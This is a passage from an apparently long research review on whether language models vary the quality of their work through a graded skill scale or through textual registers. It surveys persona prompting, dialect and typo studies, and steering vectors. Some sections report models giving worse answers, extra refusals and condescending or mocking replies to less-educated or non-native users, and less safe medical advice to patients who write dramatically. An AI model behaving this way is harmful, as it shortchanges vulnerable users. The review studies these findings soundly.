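where *p* runs from 0 to 1. If a question has two possible answers, and the right one has a probability of 90% in the strong model and 30% in the weak one, an equal blend gives it 66%. (Averaging the probabilities would give 60%.) Guidance uses the same arithmetic to go beyond one set of predictions instead of between two. The blend kept the levels in order at all three degrees of fineness. This is a useful caution for the intermediate-level test, since two fixed models and an external dial can produce a smooth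 range of accuracy without either model having a scale of skill.

### Describing mistakes instead of naming a level

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, gave seven models 100 word problems from a primary-school mathematics benchmark. In early trials, one-sentence prompts produced identical outputs whether they asked for an above-average or a below-average student. They then wrote longer descriptions. The weak student's description listed careless arithmetic, misread questions and counting on fingers, and included an instruction to make realistic mistakes. In some runs they added one worked example in which a weak student reasons badly and gets the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

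| Model | No persona | Weak student described | Description plus one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 88.0 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Four of the seven models lost between 12 and 29 percentage points of accuracy, according to figures from Senthil Kumar and colleagues, although they write that most of the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. Chat models can therefore do much worse on request, at least when the prompt describes how. Similarly, a list of bad habits affected the chess network CHSM8, but naming a low rating did not.

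When asked to act as a weak student, OpenAI's o1 wrote in a hesitant, confused style but still got 99% of the problems right. It works through a problem before it writes its reply, so it may have solved each one first and added the student's manner afterwards. If o1 were only continuing a beginner's text, neither explanation would predict the style without the mistakes.

We can infer little even from an accuracy between the extremes, such as Claude's 74%. When Claude was asked to criticise and revise its weak-student answers, its accuracy fell to 27%. The 74% could therefore reflect a student of that level, or a mixture in which about 65% of replies came from the usual assistant, at 99% accuracy, and 35% from a much weaker student, at 27%. We would need many answers from each simulated student to distinguish these possibilities, and here each gave only one.

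### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this difficulty the competence paradox, because researchers want a broadly capable model to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning when it plays a beginner. They say a simulated student should apply a given misconception wherever it is relevant, make errors that follow from what it supposedly doesn't know, and remain competent at everything else.

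Retained knowledge can't be the whole explanation. At low ratings, Maia-2 plays like a weak player, even though Jiao and colleagues found that it keeps nearly all of its basic knowledge of the board. It learned from its training games when not to use that knowledge. A chat model may have the knowledge that a beginner lacks, but little training in leaving it unused.

Another way to make a model act as a novice is to damage its knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) trained a model to give plausible wrong answers to a selected share of its questions about Python programming. Its accuracy on other questions about the same topics fell steadily, from around 75% when the share was 10% to below 50% when it was 40%. The original model scored about 85%. This method produces a stable novice, but it changes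 the model's weights, so it can't show whether the original model had a level of skill that a prompt could lower.

The problem can also get worse during a conversation. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils, with 3,339 remarks by the pupils. Each pupil had a profile that specified what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep. Xu and colleagues call it *competence leakage* when a remark reveals more knowledge or insight than the profile allows. Skipping the assigned misconception or simple method accounted for 37% of the violations in first-grade addition, 67% in third-grade subtraction and 55% in fifth-grade science. Inappropriate insight, such as noticing one's own misconception, accounted for another 8 to 12%. Together, these two kinds of over-competence made up most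 of the violations in subtraction and science but not in addition. Every conversation in the sample contained at least one violation, so these figures don't show how often leakage happens.

Xu and colleagues then took moments at which a pupil had leaked and presented them again in different ways. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original subtraction and science pupils, violated the profile in 62% of the subtraction cases when it saw only the teacher's last question, and in 88% when it also saw the original conversation before it. In science, the rate rose from 22% to 37%.

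If a model inferred a pupil's level from the text, a longer conversation should give it more evidence and keep it closer to that level. These results seem to show the opposite, but the test was biased toward that result. The researchers chose moments when the model had already leaked in conversation, so restoring the same conversation was likely to make it leak again. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, though, and the choice of cases explains less of that. A teacher's questions also lead a pupil toward the right answer, so a real child might improve too.

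More capable models generally leaked less in these tests. This counts against the simplest form of the paradox, in which greater ability makes a beginner harder to imitate convincingly. But GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more in conversations when set to reason at length than when set not to reason.

### Keeping some skills and losing others

Real students are often good at one topic and poor at another. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026) tested every combination of retained and forgotten skills in two school grades, one with four skills and the other with three. Error was the square root of the average squared difference between a model's accuracy on each skill and the target for that skill, which was 1 if the skill was retained and 0 if it was forgotten. A model that got half the questions right on every skill would have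 an error of 0.5.

Instructions alone or examples alone gave errors of 0.46 to 0.59, which is no better than that. Together they gave errors of 0.08 for fourth grade and 0.12 for fifth. These low figures seem to describe the better models. GPT-4o still answered 38% of fourth-grade fraction questions correctly when told to forget fractions, which alone makes its average error in those cases at least 0.19.

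Claude's result on the same skill was 0%. All the questions had four options, so a student who knew nothing about fractions would get about 25% right by guessing. The instructions had asked for consistent mistakes on forgotten skills, and the model seems to have worked out the right answers in order to avoid them. This shows good control over the output, but it doesn't imitate someone who can't do fractions.

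Losing one skill had little effect on the others, but the prompts had explicitly told the models to keep the other skills. A single estimate of competence should pull every skill down together in the cross-domain test, yet even a model with such an estimate could follow that instruction, so the result is weak evidence against one. A fairer test would describe a student who is hopeless at fractions, say nothing about other topics, and check whether geometry gets worse too.

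### Base models and chat models

Defenders of both explanations can reply that all these studies tested the wrong kind of model. If chat training has made a model default to the Assistant persona that Marks and colleagues describe, then asking it to be a struggling student may produce only a capable assistant's imitation of one. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, might do better if given a page of real homework to continue.

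Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026), in *BEAGLE*, describe a "competency bias" in which language models produce correct solutions even when the prompt asks for a novice, and they attribute it to training on human preferences. On a Python programming task, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved the problem in all 50 runs when told to act as a novice. Adding examples to the prompt lowered the success rate to 60%, but a different method that gave the model examples from real students' work lowered it only to 96%. Wang and colleagues didn't compare base and chat versions of the same model, so the experiment can't show that preference training causes the bias.

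Existing work directly compares how well base and chat models simulate people's answers in general, but not how well they simulate different levels of skill. *SimBench* (2025) compares a model's distribution of answers with that of a human population. Base models tended to match the human distribution better on questions where people disagreed, and chat models on questions where people agreed. If this carries over to exams, base models should be better at simulating weak students, whose answers are spread over several wrong options, and chat models at simulating strong students, who mostly agree on the right answer.

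*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence against a general loss. It tests models' knowledge of how characteristics are distributed in real populations. In every model family, the chat version did at least as well overall as the base version, though worse on a few individual tasks. Chat training may therefore leave a model's knowledge about people intact while changing the character it plays. This would also explain why Gemini did better at predicting a student than at playing one.

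### Why an instruction can fail where text succeeds

An invented example shows how little an instruction could shift a chat model from its default character. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 99.9% to an assistant who answers 99% of questions correctly and 0.1% to a student who answers 50% correctly. If an instruction to act as a student multiplies the student's odds by 20, the student's probability rises only to about 2%, and the expected accuracy falls from 99% to 98%. Suppose instead that the prompt contains three wrong answers by the same author. Each is 50 times as likely to come from the student, so together they multiply the student's odds by 125,000. The student's probability is then over 99%, and the expected accuracy is about 50%.

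The same thing would happen with a continuous scale of skill if chat training had concentrated nearly all the probability at the top. So if an instruction has no effect, that alone isn't evidence against either explanation. A model with a graded scale might not treat the instruction as evidence about the author, and a model with registers might not switch to the beginner's register. Either model might also fail to follow the instruction because the training data rarely linked its words to work of the requested quality.

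The examples in these studies don't fully test the alternative. In a chat, wrong answers in the user's message are part of the instructions or evidence about the user, but not necessarily evidence about the author of the reply. This may be why one worked mistake made Llama 3.1 70B less accurate but brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet most of the way back to its usual accuracy. The buggy solutions given to Codex were different, because the model was continuing the same file and nothing in it suggested a new author.

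## Changing the style of a prompt while keeping its content

If a model recognises a kind of text and reproduces the quality typical of it, changing only the style of a prompt should change how good the answer is. When researchers rewrite the same questions in other dialects, with typing errors or in ruder tones, accuracy usually falls, at least a little. But accuracy might fall because the new style changes the model's estimate of the author's skill, makes the question harder to read, or leads a chat model to adjust its answer to the person who seems to be asking.

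Even an ideal estimate of an author's skill would depend on style if there were no other evidence. Suppose, as before, that half the authors in the training data answer 90% of questions correctly and the other half 40%, and that the strong authors write in a polished style two-thirds of the time and the weak ones a third of the time. Given only a question, an ideal predictor would predict 73% accuracy after polished wording and 57% after rough wording. Most experiments on style use prompts like this, with a question but no worked answers, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself favour the register reading. The experiments are more useful for measuring how much style matters and how much of the effect has other causes.

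### The same problems in another dialect

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao et al., 2024) introduces ReDial, a benchmark built from seven existing tests of coding, mathematics, logic and planning. The researchers hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, to rewrite 1,216 problems in AAVE. Other people checked that the rewritten problems kept all the essential information. On average, the models solved 59.7% of the problems in standard English and 52.9% in AAVE.

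The loss was often uneven. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, but about four-fifths of that drop came from the planning problems, which made up a fifth of the benchmark. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step, it lost 4.3 points overall. If the drop came from a lower estimate of the author's general skill, scores on the non-planning problems should have fallen more than they did.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, corrected errors in the benchmark and repeated the test on eight newer models. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in standard American English and 88.0% in AAVE. Its accuracy was between 2 and 3.6 points lower in AAVE on each of the four kinds of problem. The other seven models' overall accuracy was between 1.5 and 5.7 points lower in AAVE.

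Both studies tried to rule out reading difficulty as the explanation. They measured it by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Lin and colleagues added misspellings to the standard English problems until their perplexity passed that of the AAVE versions. The larger models they tested this way, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium, still did better on the misspelled problems than on the AAVE versions. Yang found that deleting 15% of the characters raised perplexity more than AAVE did. Yet random noise and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.23 points, compared with 3.09 for AAVE.

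Perplexity is an imperfect measure of how well a model understands a text, though. A misspelled word usually has only one plausible meaning, but a model can assign low perplexity to a dialect phrase and still misinterpret it. In one of the coding problems, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and missed the instruction to give the function that name. A mistake like this makes the code fail its tests, whatever level of skill the model is imitating.

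Yang also checked whether the models did worse because they split unfamiliar spellings into awkward pieces. When nine models received the text one character at a time, the accuracy gap narrowed in four and widened in five. With ordinary input, a linear probe could identify the dialect from the activations just before the answer at least 99% of the time. The models therefore carry information about the dialect when they answer, though they may not use it or link the dialect to skill.

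Misunderstanding seems to matter in practical tasks too. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested agents that search and act on email, and they scored lower on all three benchmarks when the requests were rewritten in dialect. Scores fell even when the agent had found the right messages, so poor searching wasn't the only cause. The rewritten requests used dialect features as densely as real speakers ever do, so the test was a deliberate worst case.

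### Learner English and typing errors

In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions in the English of beginners with eight different first languages and added typing errors at three rates. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on the original questions, 80.8% with severe typing errors and between 68.8% and 73.7% in beginners' English.

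Results from another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, make it unlikely that these drops come from a single estimate of the prompt author's skill. Learner English lowered its MMLU score by about 16 points, and severe typing errors lowered it by about 6. On IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys explicit rules, learner English lowered its score by less than 1 point and typing errors by 19. If both changes simply made the author seem less competent, the one that did more harm on MMLU should also have done more harm on IFEval. More likely, each change removed different information. Learner English may lack the technical terms that a knowledge question depends on, while typing errors can garble the exact words that a rule requires.

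*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put single-character errors into legal questions and found that accuracy generally fell, but some models did not get steadily worse as the errors became more frequent.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real requests for writing help from Chinese into English at four levels of proficiency. A prompt could have different levels for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of the translated prompts to 34 open models, and another model graded the responses. Raising a prompt by one level on one of these dimensions improved the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while a tenfold increase in model size improved it by about 0.21 points.

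The responses did not reproduce the prompts' spelling mistakes, but they tended to have weaker organisation and vocabulary when the prompts did. This might reflect the model's estimate of the writer's skill. However, some tasks gave the model a text to edit, so a poor text could lead directly to a poor response. A prompt with weak content also gives the model fewer ideas to work with. When the prompt had better grammar and spelling, the grader tended to rate the response's language lower, although a single estimate of skill should have raised all the ratings together.

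### Rude questions and informal answers

Studies of tone have reached opposite conclusions. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, wrote 50 questions in five tones and found that GPT-4o was right 80.8% of the time when the prompt was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a difference of two questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) gave the same model 570 questions ten times in each tone. The model scored 88.70% with polite prompts and 89.04% with rude ones, a difference of about two questions out of 570. Tone had a clearer effect on output length, which was about 12% shorter after rude prompts.

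*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite effect in GPT and Llama models. Neutral or very polite prompts did better than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, usually by small margins, while Gemini's accuracy hardly changed. A later paper also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026) describes an earlier test of GPT-4 at eight levels of politeness. The lowest and highest scores, 73.86 and 79.09, came from neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale, while the rudest and politest prompts scored within a point of each other. The exact wording of each prompt probably mattered more than its politeness.

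These small effects count against the idea that any recognisable change of style makes a chat model write better or worse. They are less of a problem for a narrower version of the register explanation, in which only styles associated with expertise matter, because politeness is not a reliable sign of expertise.

Informality may be a stronger clue. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models that graded mathematics, programming and essays penalised informal language more than any other change of style, even when told not to. The paper suggests that informal text in the training data is more often low-quality. Both explanations of the prompt-quality effect depend on a learned association of this kind, but a model that marks informal answers down won't necessarily write worse ones after an informal prompt.

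Changing the language of a prompt has a larger effect, and it also changes what the answers contain. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five models 20 requests for advice in six languages. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English. Even after translation into English, a grading model could usually identify an answer's original language from its cultural content. Language also changed one model's accuracy on questions about particular countries, whereas different random strings added to the questions all lowered it by similar amounts. This fits the register explanation, since the prompt's language seems to select a body of text along with its assumptions and gaps. But a model that has seen little Swahili is also less able to write well in it.

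### Answers adjusted to the person asking

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put a short biography of the user before each question without changing the question. It tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions. On the misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described a user with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The effects on the science questions were smaller, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not significant there.

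The refusals suggest that the models were adjusting to the user. Claude declined to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. Because refusals counted as failures to answer correctly, the extra refusals alone could have lowered accuracy for those users by up to about 7 points. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences". If it had been imitating an uneducated author, it would have given a wrong answer instead of explaining why it was withholding the right one.

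Poole-Dayan and colleagues also judged about 44% of the refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, and some of these imitated broken English. That looks more like a switch of register, although the replies were still addressed to the user. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences contributes, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

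A similar problem affects medical advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts and gave them to four models. Colourful language raised the rate at which the models changed their self-care advice by 12.9 percentage points compared with the original messages, uncertain language by 9.8, typing errors by 7.0 and extra spaces by 6.4.

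Colourful language also caused more harmful mistakes. Gourabathina and colleagues found that the rate of errors in which self-care advice left a patient with too little care rose by 5.9 points with colourful language, compared with 1.8 with typos. The models may have taken dramatic messages less seriously, which is a judgement about the patient rather than the skill of whoever writes the reply. Extra spaces give almost no information about a patient, so any disturbance of the text may produce a change of around 6 points in these models.

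### Good style with bad reasoning

The opposite test keeps the style fixed and changes whether the work is correct. The Codex experiment did this, since a solution with one subtle bug looks much like a correct one. The bugs still lowered the quality of the next solution, so style can't have been the only cause there.

Other results on code are harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, the bug was in the function the model had to finish. One model passed 3.1% of tests when given the buggy start and 9.3% when given no partial code.

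A model can also copy a particular mistake. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) found that when the existing code contained one type of error, the model was 7 to 200 times as likely to make an error of that type. If the model were estimating general skill from the existing code, it should make other types of error more often too, but the paper compares only matching types.

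Worked examples in ordinary prose give a different result. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) describes how to write examples that look normal but contain bad reasoning. In one problem, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates, and the solution should add the numbers to get 74. The altered solution instead subtracts them to find that one sister has 10 more than the other, which doesn't help answer the question. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested GPT-4 on simple ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 did about as well with an example containing many errors as with a correct one. The paper cites several earlier studies with similar results and suggests that the example mainly supplies a format.

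This seems to favour the register reading, because the appearance of careful reasoning worked about as well as careful reasoning. But *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that flawed examples do more harm as their number grows, with accuracy falling by nearly half at 40 examples.

Both results could occur if a chat model starts by strongly assuming that the author is competent. Suppose the odds start at 10,000 to 1 in favour of a competent author, and each flawed example is 1.3 times as likely to come from an incompetent one. After four examples, the odds are still about 3,500 to 1 in favour of competence. After 40, they are nearly 4 to 1 against it. A simpler explanation is possible for tasks with only two answers, such as that paper's task of saying whether a coin ends up heads. If every example gives the wrong answer, the model may learn to reverse its answers.

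### Crossing style with correctness

A better experiment would vary style and correctness independently. Researchers would write four versions of each worked solution: polished and correct, polished and flawed, rough and correct, and rough and flawed. The model would read several solutions of one kind and then solve a new problem. The new problem would be worded the same way every time, so it would be equally easy to read.

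The table shows what each reading predicts after four solutions, using the 90% and 40% accurate authors from the start of this section. The register column assumes that the model recognises registers by style alone, and that polished text is 90% accurate and rough text 40% accurate.

| Worked solutions in the prompt | Graded-competence reading | Register reading |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | 89% | 90% |
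| Polished and flawed | 40% | 90% |
| Rough and correct | 86% | 40% |
| Rough and flawed | 40% | 40% |

The two mixed conditions distinguish between the two explanations. Style made a 16-point difference when the prompt contained only a question. But if the model is estimating the writer's skill, its estimate after four correct solutions should be only 3 points lower when those solutions are roughly written. Researchers could vary the number of solutions and see whether the effect of style shrinks as the number grows.

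The register column is a simplification, because a model might recognise a register by style and correctness together. It might then continue polished but flawed work sometimes as a textbook and sometimes as a careless student's essay. An average would hide this mixture, so the researchers should collect several answers from each continuation and look at their spread.

To measure how much of the effect comes from reading difficulty, the researchers could add a polished version with random misspellings, matched to the rough version for perplexity. They could also present the solutions either as earlier work by the answer's author or as work by the person asking. If style mattered only when the solutions were attributed to the person asking, the model would be adjusting to the user. A base model continuing a single document would be the best subject for the condition where the solutions and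 the answer share an author.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment in full. Liu and colleagues crossed learner English with typing errors, but both are surface changes. The dialect studies vary style but don't show the model any solutions, and the studies of flawed reasoning don't vary style. The studies also use different models and tasks, so we can't simply combine their results to fill in the table.

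### Registers without sharp borders

The register reading treats registers as items on a list, which some linguists who study them would dispute. Douglas Biber's multi-dimensional analysis measures many features of each text, finds groups of features that rise and fall together across texts, and scores each text on the resulting dimensions. This is closer to the factor models described earlier than to sorting texts into classes.

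In *Reconceptualizing register in a continuous situational space*, Biber, Egbert and Keller (2020) applied the method to the situations in which people produced a collection of web documents. They accept that registers are categories a culture recognises, but propose describing them by their position in a continuous space. Only some registers are well defined in that space, and some texts may belong to no recognised register. In *Extending text-linguistic studies of register variation to a continuous situational space*, Biber adds that the situation varies between texts in the same register.

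This weakens the intermediate-level test, because a model that placed each prompt in a continuous space of styles could produce work of almost any middling quality without estimating skill. The two explanations would then differ on whether skill has its own dimension or merely follows from a text's position on other dimensions. Varying style and correctness independently would still separate these possibilities, because it changes the quality of the work without changing its style.

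### Models trained on one register at a time

The register reading also assumes that each register has a fixed quality. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, give a reason to doubt this. They sorted web text with an automatic classifier, trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each of 12 categories using up to 100 billion tokens, and compared the models on nine standard benchmarks.

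The ranking of the models depended heavily on the benchmark. The model trained on how-to instructions was among the best at completing sentences and reasoning about physical objects, but among the worst on MMLU. The model trained on narratives did well on questions about social situations but barely beat guessing on the harder science questions. On average, the model trained on opinion pieces was the fourth best, while the one trained on news was among the weakest, although journalists and editors presumably write better than most people online.

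A register therefore seems to have different strengths for different tasks, rather than a single level of quality. This would explain why a change of style can help with one task and hurt another, which makes the register reading more plausible in one way. But it also makes the reading harder to test, because almost any mixed result could fit some set of strengths.

One model was trained on documents that the classifier labelled as both instructions and informational description. Its average score was higher than those of the models trained on either register alone or on a sample of all the text, and it beat both single-register models on three benchmarks. A model can therefore learn more from a blend of registers than from either one alone, so the best pure register isn't necessarily the limit for a model that has learned from blends.

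These results describe what a model can learn from text in one register, which is different from how a model trained on all registers responds to a prompt in one of them. A model trained only on recipes can't answer a chemistry question, but a general model that is continuing a recipe may have learned the answer without using it. Myntti and colleagues also chose benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and they point out that none of these would give a model trained on song lyrics a higher score for writing good ones. To measure how a register affects the quality of a model's answers, researchers would have to give one general model the same problem in each register and score the answers only for correctness.

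## Expertise inside language models and the effects of narrow training

Rewriting a prompt usually changes several things at once. Researchers can avoid some of this by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model's activations, as Karvonen did with his chess skill vector. They can also train a model further on bad work in one subject and check its work in others. Either method could serve as a cross-domain test if researchers measured the quality of the model's work in several subjects, but most have measured something else.

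### A direction for the user's expertise

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a general skill vector in a language model. Fuentes and Mueller wrote two sets of sentences that name no profession, one that sounds expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and one that sounds like a novice. They computed a steering vector in the usual way, by subtracting the novice average from the expert one, and added it at a middle layer. They also measured how far the activations after a new prompt pointed along this vector, and called the result the expertise score.

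They used 100 questions for each of 20 common occupations, written by GPT-5 to suit people from apprentices to veterans. In the chat models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, adding the vector made the answers harder to read and subtracting it made them easier, as measured by a combination of sentence length, syllables per word and the share of unfamiliar words. The size of the effect varied by occupation. In nearly every occupation, the expertise score was also higher when the user claimed to work in the question's field than when the user claimed an unrelated job. The vector therefore carries over to many fields, even though it was computed from sentences about no particular field.

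However, those sentences describe the person asking, while the answer comes from the assistant. A good teacher uses shorter words with a beginner without knowing any less. Fuentes and Mueller didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so their steering results show a change in how the model addresses the user but don't show whether its competence changed. Their comparison with base models also suggests that the model is adapting to the user. The gap in reading level between answers for adults and for children, and between answers for graduates and for people who never attended college, grew after chat training. Chat training thus seems to be partly responsible for fitting answers to the user's expertise.

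In a plain document, the person who writes "I've studied this topic in depth for years" usually writes the next sentence too. The same vector might therefore affect the implied author in a base model. Researchers could test this by steering a base model with the vector and grading its answers for correctness.

A second task makes the vector's meaning less clear. Fuentes and Mueller gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job and asked whether to hire each candidate. Adding the vector raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from about 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. Llama-3-8B's usual rate of 95% rose to 99% with the vector added and fell to 41% with it subtracted. The candidate is neither the user nor the author of the answer, so the vector may represent the competence of whomever the text is about, or a generally good impression. Vectors for leadership, adaptability and problem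 solving pointed in similar directions, and adding one for collaboration made Llama hire every candidate. The candidates Llama rejected tended to have slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

Vectors made by subtracting averages can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the properties they are named after. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed such differences for six properties of a model's state and found that a single component explained 68 to 97% of their variance. The paper interprets this component as a signal that the prompt had been modified. Probes trained to detect each property separately gave directions nearly at right angles to one another. The two sets of sentences about expertise are alike in form, which should cancel some of this shared signal, but the label on a vector is still a guess about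 what it represents. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between the size of the difference in averages and how well steering worked.

### Steering by profession and counting right answers

*Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025) did measure accuracy in several subjects. The researchers computed a vector for each of 29 roles, most of them occupations, from the difference between 128 requests that a person in that role might make and 128 general requests. They added the vectors to seven chat models and tested the models on 2,457 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU.

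The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen-7B-Chat answered correctly. The researchers tripled the length of the mathematician vector and kept the doctor vector at its original length. For the last column, they removed the teacher direction from the activations instead of adding it.

| Subject | No change | Mathematician added | Doctor added | Teacher removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 24 | 30 | 23 | 18 |
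| Electrical engineering and computing | 46 | 51 | 45 | 27 |
| Natural science | 43 | 44 | 44 | 21 |
| Medicine | 62 | 57 | 65 | 22 |
| Economics | 49 | 48 | 48 | 21 |
| Law | 54 | 50 | 55 | 30 |
| Politics | 78 | 72 | 78 | 32 |
| Psychology | 66 | 57 | 64 | 22 |

The mathematician vector improved accuracy in technical subjects but lowered it in medicine, politics and psychology, whereas a direction for general expertise would have raised it in every subject. In their larger models, Potertì and colleagues usually found gains in the matching field and related ones, and no change or losses elsewhere. This pattern fits a set of registers and a separate skill scale for each field equally well. In the smaller models, accuracy rose both inside and outside the matching field.

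The gains are doubtful. For each vector, the researchers chose the layer and position that scored best on questions from its own field, then reported the score on those same questions. Their total of 213 million runs implies about 200 combinations of layer and position per model at each strength. With 287 mathematics questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the best of 200 useless vectors could easily show a gain of 6 points. The questions have four options, so a model that got 24% right was doing no better than guessing. Changes in the other subjects are more trustworthy because those subjects played no part in the choice. For the mathematician vector, most of those changes were losses.

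In the last column, accuracy fell to around the level of guessing, about 25%, in every subject. This looks like the removal of a general ability, but a model that could no longer handle the multiple-choice format would score the same. Removing the mathematician direction changed almost nothing, even in mathematics.

These vectors also share the expertise vector's weakness, since the requests came from imagined users who were chemists and lawyers. None was made by comparing good chemists with bad ones. To make a better vector, the researchers would contrast correct and flawed work by different authors on the same problems, in subjects such as chemistry and programming, and then test the vector on subjects they hadn't used to make it.

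A model's activations contain information about correctness. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) trained linear probes to predict, while a model was still working on a problem, whether its final answer would be right. By the end of the reasoning, the probes ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. The paper warns that the direction a probe finds may not be the best one for steering. Such a probe may also be detecting that one particular solution has gone wrong, rather than estimating how often its author goes wrong.

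### Changes of character that leave accuracy alone

Anthropic's earlier work on persona vectors also found that training after the initial stage can push a model along these directions in unexpected ways. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much larger set of characters. They told three chat models to play 275 roles, from engineer to ghost, averaged the activations over each role's answers, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

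The main direction, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis, was similar in all three models. Evaluators, analysts, consultants and the models' default Assistant lay at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters lay at the other. None of the leading directions corresponded to skill. The "amateur" role stood out only on the second direction. In Gemma it was grouped with chefs, bartenders and podcasters, opposite theorists and perfectionists, but in Qwen and Llama it was grouped with teenagers and procrastinators, opposite swarms and hives.

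This is weak evidence that the models lack a scale of skill. The researchers asked questions designed to bring out character, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. An amateur and an expert could answer that the same way. The roles also differed far more in many other ways than in skill. The top directions describe what differed most in the sample, so a study of 275 programmers of varying ability might have found different ones.

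Their intervention measured accuracy. For a layer's activations *h* and an axis *v*, they replaced *h* with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far *h* lies along the axis and τ is a minimum. If the activations fall below τ, the formula moves them back up to it, and otherwise it does nothing. Applied at several layers, this cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a dangerous persona by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of rule-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and at some settings a few rose slightly.

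In this experiment, the model's character therefore changed without a matching change in accuracy, but ordinary test questions were a weak test of the intervention. Technical questions and bounded tasks already keep a model near the Assistant end of the axis, and the researchers set the minimum at about the level typical of the Assistant's answers, so the activations would seldom have needed a large correction. A more informative test would push a model toward the amateur role and then mark its mathematics. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports a test that didn't depend on such a minimum, in which adding a vector for conscientiousness changed the MMLU accuracy of five models by less than 2 percentage points in either direction. One might have expected a gain, since a more careful author should make fewer slips, but care doesn't help much when the model doesn't know a fact.

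### Why a straight line fits both readings

Even if someone found a direction that raised accuracy in many subjects, it would not show that the model's skill is graded. A model that only ever chooses between two registers would also have such a direction, and one could move along it by any amount.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain why. They assume that a model weighs just two possibilities, such as a narcissistic persona and its absence, and that its activations represent the log-odds between them along a line. Adding a vector then shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. Examples in the prompt shift them as well, and the two effects add up:

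log-odds = a m + b + γ N<sup>1−α</sup>

Here *m* is the steering strength and *N* is the number of examples of the persona in the prompt. The constant *b* reflects how likely the persona was initially, and *a*, γ and α are constants fitted to the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions at steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers. In effect, steering changes the probability the model assigns to the persona before it reads the prompt.

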